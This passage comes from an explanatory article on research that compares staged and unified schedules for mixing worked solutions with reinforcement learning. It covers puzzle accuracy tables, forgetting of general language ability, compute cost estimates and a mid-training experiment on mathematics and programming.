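The best unified versions were more accurate than the best staged version on puzzles with combined clues. They also did better on larger puzzles, including ones with 12 people, a size neither schedule used in training.

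The staged runs also show how much reward can add to the solutions. The next table gives pass@1, in percent, on puzzles with eight or nine people.

| Passes through the solutions | Peak learning rate | Familiar clues, before RL | Combined clues, before RL | Combined clues, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 78.8 | 1.19 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 87.0 | 1.86 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 90.7 | 2.02 | 15.2 |
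| 1 | 0.00005 | 65.2 | 2.09 | 12.2 |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 78.8 | 2.05 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 87.7 | 1.85 | 18.8 |

Every version started at about 1–2% on combined clues and improved a great deal, although none of the solutions had shown such a clue. In the version that finished best, pass@16 rose from 12.8% to 73.5%. The model apparently had to learn the separate steps from the solutions, but could then learn to combine them from reward.

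The version that scored highest on combined clues before reinforcement learning finished last. It also started with the highest pass@16, at 16.0%, so pass@k did not predict which version would improve most.

### What the staged versions forgot

Staged training badly damaged the model's general language ability, which makes the comparison between the schedules less clear. The model's average loss on ordinary text was 2.54 after pretraining and stayed there with unified training. In the staged version with the best final accuracy, the loss had risen to 12.36 before reinforcement learning began, which is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

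The staged versions trained only on puzzle solutions, without the general text of a typical mid-training mixture, so some of the advantage of unified training may come from keeping web text in the mixture rather than from combining solutions with rewards. In controls closer to ordinary mid-training, Song and colleagues mixed solutions into pretraining but used none during reinforcement learning. Adding solutions during reinforcement learning as well helped further, but less consistently. On the smaller puzzles, a moderate number of solutions worked best after the heaviest mixing in pretraining, while on larger puzzles more solutions were generally better.

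Unified training also had more chances to produce a good result. The researchers picked its best results from 25 combinations of settings, not counting the controls, but picked the best staged results from only six. They ran each combination with two seeds, so some of unified training's lead could be luck.

Unified training also uses more computation when it adds solutions to each update. To compare costs, Song and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

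C = 6N × (pretraining tokens + solution tokens) + 8N × rollout tokens

where N is the number of parameters. Zhang and colleagues counted 10 operations for each rollout token, not 8, because they also ran a reference model. At the limit of 2,048 tokens per rollout, the 6,000 updates on the smaller puzzles would cost as much as pretraining on about 8.4 billion tokens.

By this measure, unified training led to higher accuracy at the smallest and largest budgets, and staged training did at some budgets in between. On the puzzles with 12 people, unified training was better at almost every budget.

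### Extra text for a model that already has it

Song and colleagues also ran a test with real mid-training data, using a 760-million-parameter model that had already been mid-trained on 17.7 billion tokens. They gave it extra text from a similar 240-million-token mixture before reinforcement learning on mathematics, during it, or not at all.

The timing of the extra text hardly affected mathematics scores. From a starting average of 12.2% on MATH500 and GSM8K, the model reached 24.8% without the extra text, 24.2% with the text added before reinforcement learning, and 23.9% when the text made up 5% of the training tokens during reinforcement learning. But the extra text was about 1.4% as large as the mid-training the model had already received, so this experiment provides little evidence about a model that lacks the right data.

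The timing seemed to matter more for the next task. After the mathematics training, the version with 5% text averaged 15.9% on two programming tests, compared with 20.6% for the staged version. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning on programming for both, with no text added, and the version with 5% text finished higher on both tests. The earlier data appears to have led to a larger RL gain, but the text may not be the cause, because the comparison leaves out the unified version with no extra text and the two schedules had used somewhat different training software.

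### Whether the data has to come first

In all the puzzle runs, the model trained on worked solutions before it received any reward, so the runs don't directly test whether that order is necessary. But rewards alone would probably have failed, because MaxRL learns nothing from a question the model never answers correctly. Before it had seen any solutions, the model got none of about 65,000 attempts right on the puzzles with combined clues, and it solved none of the puzzles with familiar clues either.

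If the researchers had introduced solutions and rewards at the same time, the first updates would have come almost entirely from the solutions. Rewards would have contributed once the solutions had helped the model succeed on some attempts. The model therefore needs some useful data before rewards can have an effect, but that data can arrive after reinforcement learning begins.

That data also doesn't have to consist of worked solutions to the training questions. Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was more effective than supervised fine-tuning when worked solutions were scarce. Their model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics in pretraining, so it produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to start from.

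The case for supplying data early is stronger when a model lacks a broad range of knowledge and reasoning, as in *Front-Loading Reasoning*. But the comparison in that paper varies both the timing and the amount of data. A better experiment would give three copies of a model the same reasoning text and the same number of rollouts. One copy would get the text before reinforcement learning, another throughout it, and the third halfway through. If all three performed equally well at the end, a developer could fill a gap in the data at any of these points. If the third copy stayed behind however long the researchers trained it, they would have good reason to think the effect of earlier data is permanent.
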